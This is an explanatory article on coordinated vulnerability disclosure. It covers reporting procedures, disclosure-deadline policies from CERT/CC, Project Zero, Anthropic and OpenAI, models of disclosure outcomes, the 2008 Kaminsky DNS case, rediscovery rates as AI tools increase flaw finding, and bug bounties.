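Suppose Ana's web shop licensed its software from another firm, and Ana decides to report the invoice flaw to that firm. She first has to confirm the flaw, since she may have misunderstood what she found. She could open a second account and check whether it lets her read the invoices from her first. Nobody else knows yet, and she can still decide to do nothing. She should avoid dropping hints. CERT/CC warns that even a casual remark about finding interesting things in a product can send other people looking for them.

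Next Ana has to contact the vendor, but her message may not reach anyone who understands it. Rain Forest Puppy advised researchers to check the product's documentation and the vendor's website, then write to likely addresses, such as those beginning with "security" or "support". If none of these works, she can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to find the right person.

The vendor should then acknowledge the report. An automatic reply doesn't count under Rain Forest Puppy's policy. If the vendor stays silent, RCE Security waits ten working days before it publishes, twice as long as Rain Forest Puppy does. Ana would do better to try a coordinator before publishing, because publishing could expose the invoices of customers who had nothing to do with the vendor's silence.

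The vendor has to confirm the flaw by reproducing it and decide how urgent it is. It may fail to reproduce the flaw, or insist that the software works as intended. Ana should answer the vendor's questions and send a harmless proof of concept, which also helps her avoid publishing a flaw that doesn't exist. If the vendor understands the report and still denies the problem, she can take it to a coordinator or publish her evidence.

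Fixing the flaw can take an hour or many months, depending on how much other code relies on the faulty part. The vendor may also set the fix aside for other work. Many researchers therefore set a disclosure deadline, such as RCE Security's 45 days. If criminals start using the flaw before then, *Reporting security issues*, the policy of the security company Rapid7, gives priority to warning customers so that they can protect themselves.

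The flaw also needs an identifier, so that people can tell whether two reports describe the same problem. The usual identifier is a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog, but a flaw published outside the usual procedure may not get one. foo.be's *Acknowledging Reality in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes GCVE, another identifier system, which accepts flaws however people disclosed them. Ignoring inconvenient disclosures would leave defenders less informed, and including them doesn't imply approval of how they were made.

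The vendor then writes an advisory, a notice that explains which versions have the flaw, what an attacker could do with it, and how customers can protect themselves. The vendor may play down the danger or leave out Ana's name. She can publish her own account. Rain Forest Puppy adds that a researcher who gets no credit may not give that vendor advance notice again.

Ideally, Ana and the vendor publish on the same day, but somebody else may publish first, or seem about to. In 2014, Google and the security firm Codenomicon separately found Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, at around the same time. When the second report arrived, the OpenSSL team suspected a leak and quickly published the flaw. CERT/CC considers this a failure of coordination. If a third party publishes first, Ana protects very little by staying silent, and RCE Security's policy is to publish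 immediately.

### Standards and coordinators

Two international standards cover the vendor's side of this procedure. ISO/IEC 29147 deals with receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 with investigating and fixing the flaw. BSI's *Multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling* explains how to apply them when a flaw affects several vendors. Ana can cite the standards when she complains that a vendor hasn't answered her e-mail, though they can't force it to reply.

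A European Union directive requires coordinated disclosure processes. Vecstaudžs and Osis (2025) report in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process Key Dimensions Set* that each member state has chosen its own approach. Some countries still take reports by e-mail, while Latvia has built a dedicated platform.

Most of a coordinator's work is finding the right people and keeping them talking. CERT/CC (2022) counted 434,000 e-mails about 46,000 cases between 1993 and 2020, an average of about nine per case. Coordinators also have to decide who else should be told early. In 2001, CERT/CC kept flaws from the public for 45 days but told its paying subscribers immediately. Schneier objected that a group of insiders creates problems of its own.

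### Seventy possible histories

Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, wanted to measure how well all this works. Their model follows six events in the life of a flaw:

| Letter | Event |
|---|---|
| V | The vendor learns about the flaw |
| F | The vendor has a fix ready |
| D | Someone installs the fix on the vulnerable systems |
| P | The public learns about the flaw |
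| X | Someone publishes an exploit |
| A | Someone observes attacks that use the flaw |

Six events can occur in 720 orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). But a vendor has to know about a flaw (V) before it can have a fix ready (F), and the fix has to be ready before anyone can install it (D), which leaves 120 orders. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* makes two more assumptions. If the public learns about a flaw before the vendor does, the vendor learns next, and if an exploit comes out before the public knows, the public learns next. That leaves 70 possible histories.

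CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists 12 preferences about the order of events in a disclosure. Three events (the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, and the fix is deployed) should each come before three others (the public learns of the flaw, someone publishes an exploit, and attacks begin), which makes nine preferences. The public should also learn of the flaw before anyone publishes an exploit and before attacks begin. The last preference is for a public exploit to come before attacks, because if attacks are going to happen anyway, defenders are worse off when only the attackers have the exploit. This doesn't mean that people should publish exploits.

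In the best order of events, the vendor learns of the flaw, prepares a fix, and the fix is deployed before the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks begin, in that order. This satisfies all 12 preferences. The worst order satisfies none: attacks begin, an exploit becomes public, the public learns of the flaw, and only then does the vendor learn of it, prepare a fix, and see it deployed. A company that runs its own web service can achieve the best order, but customers who run the software themselves usually have to hear about a fix before they can install it.

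### Skill or luck?

Vendors can get a good result by chance. To estimate how often, Householder and Spring assume that every event that could happen next is equally likely. For a fix to be ready before the public knows about a flaw, the vendor must first learn about it before the public does and before anyone publishes an exploit, which would also inform the public. With three equally likely events, the vendor learns first one time in three. The fix must then be ready before either of the other two events, which again happens one time in three, so the overall chance is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or about 11%. Getting the fix installed before the public knows adds a third step with the same odds, which lowers the chance to 1/27, or 3.7%.

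CERT/CC's *Discriminating Skill and Luck in Observations* then compares this chance with what really happened:

skill = (observed share − share expected by luck) / (1 − share expected by luck)

A score of 0 is no better than luck, and 1 is perfect. For example, luck alone would let vendors learn of 75% of flaws before attacks begin. A vendor who learns of 70% in time scores (0.70 − 0.75) / 0.25 = −0.2, which is worse than luck, even though 70% may sound competent.

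Microsoft did much better. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* covers 2,694 flaws that the company patched between March 2017 and May 2020. For 2,610 of them, or 97%, the patch was ready before the public knew about the flaw, which gives a skill score of about 0.97. For 99%, the patch was ready before anyone had seen attacks, but that figure counts a flaw as a success if nobody ever attacked it. The skill score also includes factors other than skill that make results better than random, such as attackers' lack of interest.

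Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, applied the model to flaws that attackers used. For two years, they rented about 300 cloud servers at a time, kept changing the servers' internet addresses, and recorded the traffic that strangers sent. They found attacks on 63 newly published flaws in products from 40 vendors. The average skill score was only 0.37. A fix was ready before the public knew about the flaw in 13% of cases, barely more often than expected by chance.

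Pauley and colleagues had no good data on patches, so they counted a fix as ready when Cisco released a rule for detecting and blocking the attack. The 13% therefore mainly reflects how rarely Cisco had a rule ready in advance, and doesn't show that other vendors are that much worse than Microsoft. The researchers suggest telling companies that write such rules about a flaw before it is published, because customers can install a rule faster than a software update. If Cisco had released on the day of publication every rule it actually released within the following month, protection would have been in place before the first attack for 65% of flaws, rather than just over half.

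Pauley and colleagues also criticize the model for ignoring time. A fix that arrives a day after the first attack counts as the same failure as one that arrives a year later. In their data, the defense often arrived only a few days after the first attack, and most attacks came after it was available. Blocking rules could have stopped about 95% of the attack traffic, which looks far better than a skill score of 0.37.

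### Dan Kaminsky and the internet's address book

In early 2008, Dan Kaminsky of the security firm IOActive found a serious flaw in the domain name system (DNS). DNS translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A DNS server stores the answers it receives, so an attacker who gets it to accept a false one can send everyone who uses that server to a fake website.

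Attackers already knew they could try this by guessing a number between 0 and 65,535 that a genuine answer would contain. A wrong guess usually meant a long wait before the next attempt, but Kaminsky found a way around the wait. According to *Responsible Disclosure*, a CERT/CC case study (Faber, 2008), the fix made servers vary a second number too, raising the number of combinations to about a billion. That made the attack much harder but not impossible.

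The flaw was in the design of DNS, so it affected many companies' products. CERT/CC heard about it on 19 March, and experts met at Microsoft on 31 March to agree on a plan. CERT/CC then sent about 150 vendors a survey to find out which of them had written their own DNS software. The survey gave no details of the flaw, which CERT/CC explained only later. On 8 July, most of the vendors released patches together, a joint release that ADTmag's *Massive Patch Coming for DNS Vulnerability* (2008) called unprecedented.

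Kaminsky planned to keep the details secret for another month, until his talk at the Black Hat conference, to give people time to install the patches. Rich (2008), in *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS*, notes that the patches, unusually, did not immediately reveal the flaw. Kaminsky also asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw, but Edge (2008), in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*, reports that they largely ignored him.

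Some experts doubted that Kaminsky had found anything new. Liquidmatrix Security Digest recorded that one of them, Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano, took back his doubts. A timeline by DNS-OARC, an organization for people who run DNS servers, shows that Kaminsky privately gave skeptical colleagues the details on 9 July. On 21 July, the researcher Halvar Flake published a guess on his blog. eWeek reported that Matasano, which knew the details, posted a confirmation. The company quickly removed the post, but others had already copied it. *Details of DNS Flaw Leaked* (Zetter, 2008) reported that Kaminsky told everyone to patch immediately and stay late at work if necessary.

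Working exploits appeared two days after the leak, and the first confirmed attacks came a week after that. One of those attacks, on an AT&T server, affected the person who first published an exploit.

In *The DNS Vulnerability*, Schneier thought that too many people knew the secret for it to last. But the vendors apparently kept it from March to July, and it leaked publicly when an outsider guessed the flaw and a firm confirmed the guess. Kaminsky had run into a problem that Schneier had described in 2001, which is that announcing a flaw without details invites people to say it isn't real. To convince the doubters, he had to tell more people, which made a leak more likely.

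Faber concluded that responsible disclosure had worked. He measured how quickly people installed the patch, and found that the share of vulnerable home computers fell from 70% to 47% after the first weekend. Home users had mostly finished patching by 4 August, two days before the talk. He thought the month's delay would have been long enough, and that the long secret period before the patch had added very little risk. But Faber worked for the organization that coordinated the release, and nobody can rule out that an attacker used the flaw undetected before July.

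The model gives a rough idea of how much harm the leak did. For home users, the order was V, F, P, X, A, D, which satisfies nine of the 12 preferences. If the secret had lasted until the talk, most would have installed the patch before any exploit appeared, and the order V, F, P, D, X, A would have satisfied 11. A separate group of servers that Faber studied was patched more slowly. About a quarter were still vulnerable after a month, so they would have been open to attack even if Matasano had never published its post.

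## How long should a flaw stay secret?

Researchers commonly give vendors 30 to 120 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, or about seven days if criminals are already using it. A long deadline gives the vendor time to write and test a patch, but it also gives other people time to find the same flaw and perhaps use it. In 2026, AI models that search code for flaws made that risk much more pressing, and Anthropic responded by cutting its deadline for serious flaws by two thirds.

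### Why set a date at all?

Suppose Ana tells the web shop's vendor that she will publish the invoice flaw in 90 days. The vendor might need a day to write the missing check and several weeks to make sure it doesn't lock customers out of their own invoices. The vendor might also ignore her e-mail until day 80. Because the date is fixed, Ana doesn't have to judge the vendor's excuses.

If the firm misses the date, she has to publish a flaw that has no patch or back down.

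### From 45 days to 90

CERT/CC (2000) announced on the Bugtraq mailing list that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Until then, it had waited for a fix before publishing. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", according to Government Technology. He also thought people would blame CERT/CC whatever it did.

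CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day rule, but it allows an earlier or later date in some cases, such as when attacks have begun or when the fix requires a change to an established standard.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's products and other companies', allows 90 days. Its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the date. Google Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. (The team calls that older arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", although many people now use the term for policies with deadlines too.)

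The team has changed its rule several times. In 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors who promise a fix within that time, partly because one vendor's monthly patches had been due two days after a deadline. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days before disclosing a flaw, even if the vendor fixed it early. The team's manager, Tim Willis, called this policy "simple, consistent and fair" in ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*.

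A year later, Project Zero added time for users to install the patch, as ITPro reported in *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. If the vendor fixes the flaw within 90 days, Project Zero now waits another 30 days before publishing the details. A flaw fixed on day 20 becomes public on day 50, and one fixed on day 90 becomes public on day 120. If the flaw is still unfixed on day 90 and no fix is due within the grace period, Project Zero publishes the details that day.

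Google Project Zero gives vendors seven days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using, with three days' grace. By July 2025 Google had extended its deadlines in only ten of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of many processors, which stayed secret for 216 days.

### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

Vendors usually meet Google Project Zero's deadline. By July 2025, they had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, and Project Zero had published the other 95 without a patch. After Project Zero added a two-week grace period, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238, about one fix in eight, during the grace period. This suggests that many vendors plan their work around the deadline.

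Before the two-week grace period was introduced, vendors fixed about 83% of flaws within 90 days, a rough estimate made by subtracting the later figures from the totals. Afterward, they fixed about 85% within 90 days and 96.9% with the extra two weeks, so most of the improvement came from the added time.

Nobody knows how long the same fixes would have taken without a deadline. Project Zero reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But the team chose both examples, and the vendors may have had other reasons to improve. Some vendors also put Project Zero's reports ahead of those without a deadline, so other researchers may have waited longer.

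Project Zero also argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws does little harm. An attacker usually needs several flaws to take over a modern device, and each report typically describes only one. Anyone skilled enough to find the others and combine them could probably manage without the report. The argument was reasonable for human attackers in 2019, but it depends on the remaining work being difficult, and AI models can now do much of it.

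### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing flaws within about a week of reporting them to vendors. Each notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025).

The notices are meant for companies that build products out of other companies' parts. A chipmaker might fix a flaw in its software, but phone users stay vulnerable until the phone manufacturer adds the fix to an update. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". A manufacturer that sees the notice can ask the chipmaker about the fix before it is ready.

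Willis expects the notices to attract attention to unfixed flaws but not to help attackers much, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. His argument is convincing for a large product such as Android. But an attacker learns much more from a notice about a small, rarely examined program, because it reveals that there is something serious to find there. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a related warning from Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit.

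A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) observed that Google also benefits commercially when these notices make people lose confidence in its competitors' products, but that half of the flaws then listed were in Google's own products.

The trial was still running in November 2026. *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public list of notices, included several flaws reported to Apple on 30 October. Their deadline was 28 January 2027, so the team had kept its 90-day limit.

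### How often do two people find the same flaw?

A secret flaw is safe only while nobody else finds it, so the best disclosure deadline depends on how often flaws are rediscovered. Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of that rate.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private group's collection of zero-day flaws and exploits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* summarizes the results. The chance that someone else would find and publish one of these flaws was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years. But 40% of the flaws became public over the whole life of the collection, so Ablon warned in a joint talk, Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), that the rate depends heavily on the period examined.

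Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often different people reported the same flaw to a vendor. They used only fairly serious flaws:

| Software | Years | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
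| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

An earlier version of the paper had higher rates for Chrome and Firefox. Some of the Chrome duplicates were repeats by the same person or by Google's automatic testing system, so the researchers checked the records by hand and removed them.

The two studies' results differ partly because RAND measured how often a flaw in a private collection became public, while Herr and colleagues measured how often two parties told the vendor about the same flaw, counting the vendor's own staff and testing tools as one of the parties. RAND's flaws had also been chosen for turning into exploits, and may have been harder to find than a typical flaw in a browser with a bug bounty, which attracts many people to the same code. RAND's sample was also small. It had 207 flaws, and Herr and colleagues estimate that only about 127 had dates good enough for this purpose.

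Both methods probably miss cases. A criminal who finds a flaw usually keeps quiet about it. Once a patch is out, researchers have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only up to that point. Records can also be incomplete. OpenSSL's records credit only one of Heartbleed's two finders, so Heartbleed isn't one of the two duplicates in the table.

The higher figures are more relevant to setting a deadline because they come from flaws that researchers reported to vendors. But most people who rediscovered those flaws also reported them, which does no harm. Neither study measured how often criminals find a flaw while the vendor is working on it.

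### From a yearly rate to a deadline

If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, a simple formula converts a yearly rate into a figure for any deadline:

chance of rediscovery within *T* years = 1 − exp(−*rT*)

Here *r* is the rate per year at which others find the flaw, and exp(−*rT*) is the chance that nobody else has found it by time *T*. If we know the share of flaws that people find again within a year, *r* is −ln(1 − share). For RAND's 5.7%, *r* is about 0.059. Ninety days is 0.247 years, so the chance that someone else finds the flaw in that time is 1 − exp(−0.059 × 0.247), or about 1.4%.

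| Share found again within a year | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 21.9% (Android) | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 50% (invented) | 1.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% | 15.7% |

Suppose a researcher reports 100 flaws, and the vendor always releases its fix just before the deadline. At RAND's rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would prevent about one rediscovery before the fix. If half of all flaws were found again within a year, the shorter deadline would prevent about ten. But the vendor may be unable to fix some flaws in 30 days, and those would become public without a patch.

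Suppose that publishing a flaw before it is patched does as much harm as a rediscovery. At RAND's rate, the shorter deadline is then worthwhile only if it causes less than one extra publication of an unpatched flaw per 100 flaws. At the higher rate, it can cause up to ten. In practice, publication is more dangerous in one way, because all criminals can learn of the flaw at once. But customers can learn of it too, and switch off the vulnerable product or protect it in some other way.

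The formula's assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. In the Chrome data, 6.9% of flaws had a second report within a month, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. A constant rate that gave 10.2% in a year would give only 0.9% in the first month, and the actual figure was nearly eight times that. Some flaws are probably so easy to find that several people find them almost at once. The count also slows as patches come out and people stop reporting.

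Because of this early burst, even a 30-day deadline comes too late for most rediscoveries. For every 100 Chrome flaws, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would have avoided 2.6 rediscoveries, somewhat more than the 1.7 the formula predicts. Another 6.9 would still have happened in the first month. For every 100 Android flaws, the shorter deadline would have avoided 6.3 rediscoveries and come too late for 13.9, though Google supplied those dates only by month.

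### When AI models look for flaws

The number of known flaws grew sharply in 2026. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. They say the increase began in April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July.

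Models also seem to have made rediscovery more common. In April, Jacob Bachmeyer argued on a security mailing list that people who ask a model similar questions will get similar answers, so everyone should treat a flaw found by a model as already public. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, replied that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy.

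The closest thing to a measured rate is an estimate from the same discussion by Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing program Samba. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, he estimates that people report "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security flaws more than once. This is one developer's impression of one project, and he doesn't say how far apart the reports arrive. A third is more than the 2017 share for any of the four programs, but those counts left out minor flaws, which people seem to rediscover more often.

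Another problem with the formula follows from Bachmeyer's argument. When a company releases a better model, many people may point it at the same code in the same week, so rediscoveries could come in bursts. A flaw found with an unreleased model may stay secret for months and then become easy to find the day a similar model reaches the public. The vendor could learn little about that danger from the number of days since the report.

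Attacks have so far grown less than discoveries. The security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that were found with AI help and published in the first half of 2026. CyberScoop (2026) reports that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. But these figures cover only confirmed attacks, and they end before most of the year's surge in discoveries.

Attackers did become faster. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80. That median covers only flaws that were attacked, and the vast majority never were. About 23% of the attacks had begun by the day of disclosure. In those cases, a criminal may have known about the flaw while the vendor was still working on it.

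### Anthropic's 30 days

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, sets new deadlines for flaws that the company finds in other people's software. They apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027:

| Situation | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Any other severity | 90 days | 45 days |
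| Attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| No reply from the maintainer, so Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic gives two reasons for departing from the old deadlines, which were based on the assumptions that people had to write the fixes and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. It says models can now help write fixes, and that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. It doesn't publish a rediscovery rate, so outsiders can't check whether 30 days is a better limit than 20 or 60. The shorter limit for severe flaws makes sense if attackers can do more damage with them, though severe flaws aren't necessarily quicker to fix.

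The policy has exceptions. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The new limits also don't apply to flaws that a model has found and no person has checked, including those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz notes that Anthropic didn't say which deadline applies to those flaws (*Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026).

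Anthropic had not kept strictly to its old 90-day deadline either. When it announced the change, it had still not made public serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Zorz points out that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one, which suggests that some projects will miss the new deadline too.

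### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI has focused more on who should learn about a flaw before the public does. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced the company's policy for reporting flaws in other people's software. In October 2026, OpenAI proposed a further plan for critical flaws that affect many products. The proposal followed a two-month effort to fix two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites.

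Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the plan's five stages:

1. The maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also have AI models look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Organizations that need time to prepare get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary defense, for example, while a security firm writes rules to block attacks.
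3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. The patch comes out, and everyone involved publishes advice and helps people install it.

The maintainers decide who gets early notice. They consider whether an organization can protect others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. They would reconsider the disclosure date if the flaw leaked, attacks began, a public patch revealed the flaw or delays in fixing it put users at greater risk. The plan sets no fixed number of days, and OpenAI asked maintainers and others how long flaws should stay secret.

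Telling more organizations about a flaw early lets more of them prepare, but any of them might leak it. If 50 organizations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with third parties because of this risk and because it has seen sharing early slow down patches.

The security firm Calif found one of the two PHP flaws with an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that another firm, Wiz, independently found both. Rediscovery was therefore a real possibility during those two months, though Wiz was honest and joined the effort. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the participants almost managed to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready, but the process broke down at the end. Companies rushed to install the patches, and many websites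 went offline as a precaution.

### Volunteers and slow updates

Shorter deadlines are hardest on volunteers. Suppose a maintainer has six hours a week for an open-source project and needs four hours to fix each flaw. She can fix six flaws in 30 days and 19 in 90. If ten serious reports arrive together, she can fix them all within 90 days, but under a 30-day deadline four flaws become public without a patch. She also has to spend some of her hours weeding out worthless reports.

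But if ten reports arrive every month, she will fall behind under either deadline, and the longer one will only delay the first fix she misses. She needs fewer reports at a time, or help with the fixes. Anthropic says it agrees on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project, and includes a patch or a temporary defense where possible. This works well if Anthropic is the only company sending her reports, but she may also hear from a dozen others.

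A ready-made patch saves less time than it seems, because somebody still has to check that it doesn't break anything. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator within about a week. Hendrix and Faler write that these outages suggest the rush to patch is causing failures. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI can't replace a process that depends on people and trust.

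Supporters of short deadlines reply that attackers won't wait for volunteer maintainers. If a criminal can find the flaw with the same model, longer secrecy does more for the maintainer's schedule than for users' safety. This argument is strong when public models can find the flaw easily, but much weaker when it took a skilled researcher weeks to find with an unreleased model.

Even when a patch is ready, some customers can't install it quickly. Bagnall has colleagues whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades to OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, while programs on their own computers update themselves without anyone noticing. He suggests the two kinds of software may need different security procedures. Keeping a flaw secret for 30 days after the patch is plenty for a program that updates itself overnight, but it may not be long enough for OpenStack.

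Withholding the details longer would help the slower customers only a little, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. Bagnall notes that models have made this easier, and he sees that as a reason for everyone affected to release their patches at the same time, even if the flaw is no longer much of a secret.

Rediscovery also limits how much time a patient researcher can give a vendor. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days, while Anthropic allows 30 for serious flaws. If both companies report the same serious flaw on the same day, the vendor has only 30 days.

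## What do bug bounties change?

A bug bounty lets a researcher sell a report to the vendor instead of giving it away. The money brings in more people, but it also lets the vendor pay them to stay silent and rewards those who send in many reports. In 2026, AI models made reports almost effortless to write, and well-known programs limited submissions, cut rewards or closed. AI companies meanwhile offered larger rewards for attacks on their own models, sometimes only if the finder kept the attack secret.

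### How a bounty works

Suppose the web shop Ana wants to test runs a bounty. Before she tests anything, she should read the bounty's scope (the systems and kinds of flaw the shop will pay for) and its rules. Google, for example, asks people not to sneak into its offices, try phishing attacks on its employees or overload its services. Many programs also offer safe harbor.

Someone then triages the report, checking whether the flaw is real, new and in scope, and how severe it is. The severity largely determines the reward. Apple wants a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept, with numbered steps for reproducing the problem.

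If several people report the same flaw, usually only one of them gets paid. Apple pays for the first complete report, even if a vaguer one arrived earlier, so nobody can secure the reward by sending a two-line message first. But someone who spends a week on a careful report and sends it an hour too late gets nothing. This may happen more often now that AI models lead people to the same flaws.

Apple usually decides on the reward after it has fixed the flaw, and anyone who publishes before the fix loses it. Apple pays sooner if the researcher captures a "target flag", a piece of data in the system that proves how far an attack got.

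### Free reports and secret sales

Many vendors accept reports through a disclosure program but pay nothing for them. The finder may get thanks and public credit, and has no payment to lose by setting a disclosure deadline.

Brokers buy exploits and resell them, often to governments that want to break into phones or computers. An exploit can lose its value once the vendor fixes the flaw, so the seller has to keep the flaw secret from the vendor as well as the public. Exploits can stay useful for years, as RAND's average of 6.9 years suggests, and a buyer may pay a lot for that. Ana's invoice flaw would be worth little to a buyer because the shop could fix it overnight.

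Apple offers up to $2 million for chains of exploits like those used in sophisticated real attacks, and bonuses can bring the total above $5 million, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). A broker would want these exploits too, but Apple may not have to match a broker's price, because a researcher who sells to Apple gets public credit and doesn't have to worry about whom the buyer will use the exploits to spy on.

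### The price of silence

A bounty looks less like extortion than the payments Rain Forest Puppy discouraged, because the vendor announces the reward in advance. But a bounty also gives the vendor some power over the researcher.

Suppose the shop owes Ana $5,000 once it fixes the flaw, and six months later it still hasn't. Without a reward, she could publish on her deadline and lose nothing, but now she would lose the $5,000. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days, but it bans researchers from publishing until the fix, however long that takes. Private notice depends on the threat of publication, and a large reward weakens that threat. Google Project Zero can keep to its deadlines more easily because its researchers earn a salary.

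Researchers' silence also protects customers while the vendor works on a patch. A bounty program could keep most of that protection by letting researchers publish after a fixed period without losing the reward.

### Who earns the money?

Apple has awarded over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports that Google paid nearly $12 million to 660 researchers in 2024, an average of about $18,000.

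These averages probably make bug hunting look better paid than it is, because a few large rewards can raise them sharply. Apple has paid several rewards of $500,000. If one hunter earns that much and 99 others earn $2,000 each, the average is about $7,000. The averages also leave out everyone who searched and earned nothing. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, most of the reported bounty incomes were below $30,000 a year.

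### When reports became cheap

Vendors don't charge bounty hunters for time spent reviewing bad reports. Suppose a careful researcher spends 40 hours on a report that has a 50% chance of earning $2,000. The researcher makes $25 an hour on average. Someone else has an AI model write a report every five minutes and checks none of them. If 1% of those reports earn $2,000, this person makes $240 an hour. But if each report takes an hour to review, the vendor spends an average of 100 hours for each flaw it learns about.

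This became a serious problem for curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, announced that the bounty, which had started in April 2019, would end on 31 January 2026. The project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'" in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

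In March, curl began taking reports through HackerOne again, this time without rewards. The junk reports had largely disappeared, but *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes reports arriving at about double the 2025 rate, almost all with signs of AI use. About 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before AI-written reports became common. More of the others now identified ordinary bugs.

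Ending the rewards may well have reduced the junk reports, but curl's experience can't show by how much. AI models were also improving, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend as curl. Apple and GitHub, which still paid, were complaining about bad reports that summer, which fits the idea that the money had caused the junk. But they are also more famous, so they probably attract more beginners.

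Good reports also take time to handle. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). If the share of real vulnerabilities stayed the same, the team had to fix about one vulnerability a week. Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concerns about his working hours for the first time.

The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One person e-mailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. Paying customers could still get support, but no new ones signed up, which he takes as a sign that companies using curl weren't worried. They may not have noticed the pause. Stenberg doubts that it helped attackers, but admits that he doesn't know yet.

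### GitHub's two price lists

GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, kept its bounty but split it in two. It had said in an earlier post that it welcomed AI-assisted research but was getting too many reports that showed no real harm. It began rewarding minor improvements with merchandise instead of cash. Bug hunters are unlikely to welcome this change, since merchandise came last among the ten benefits that Akgul and colleagues asked about.

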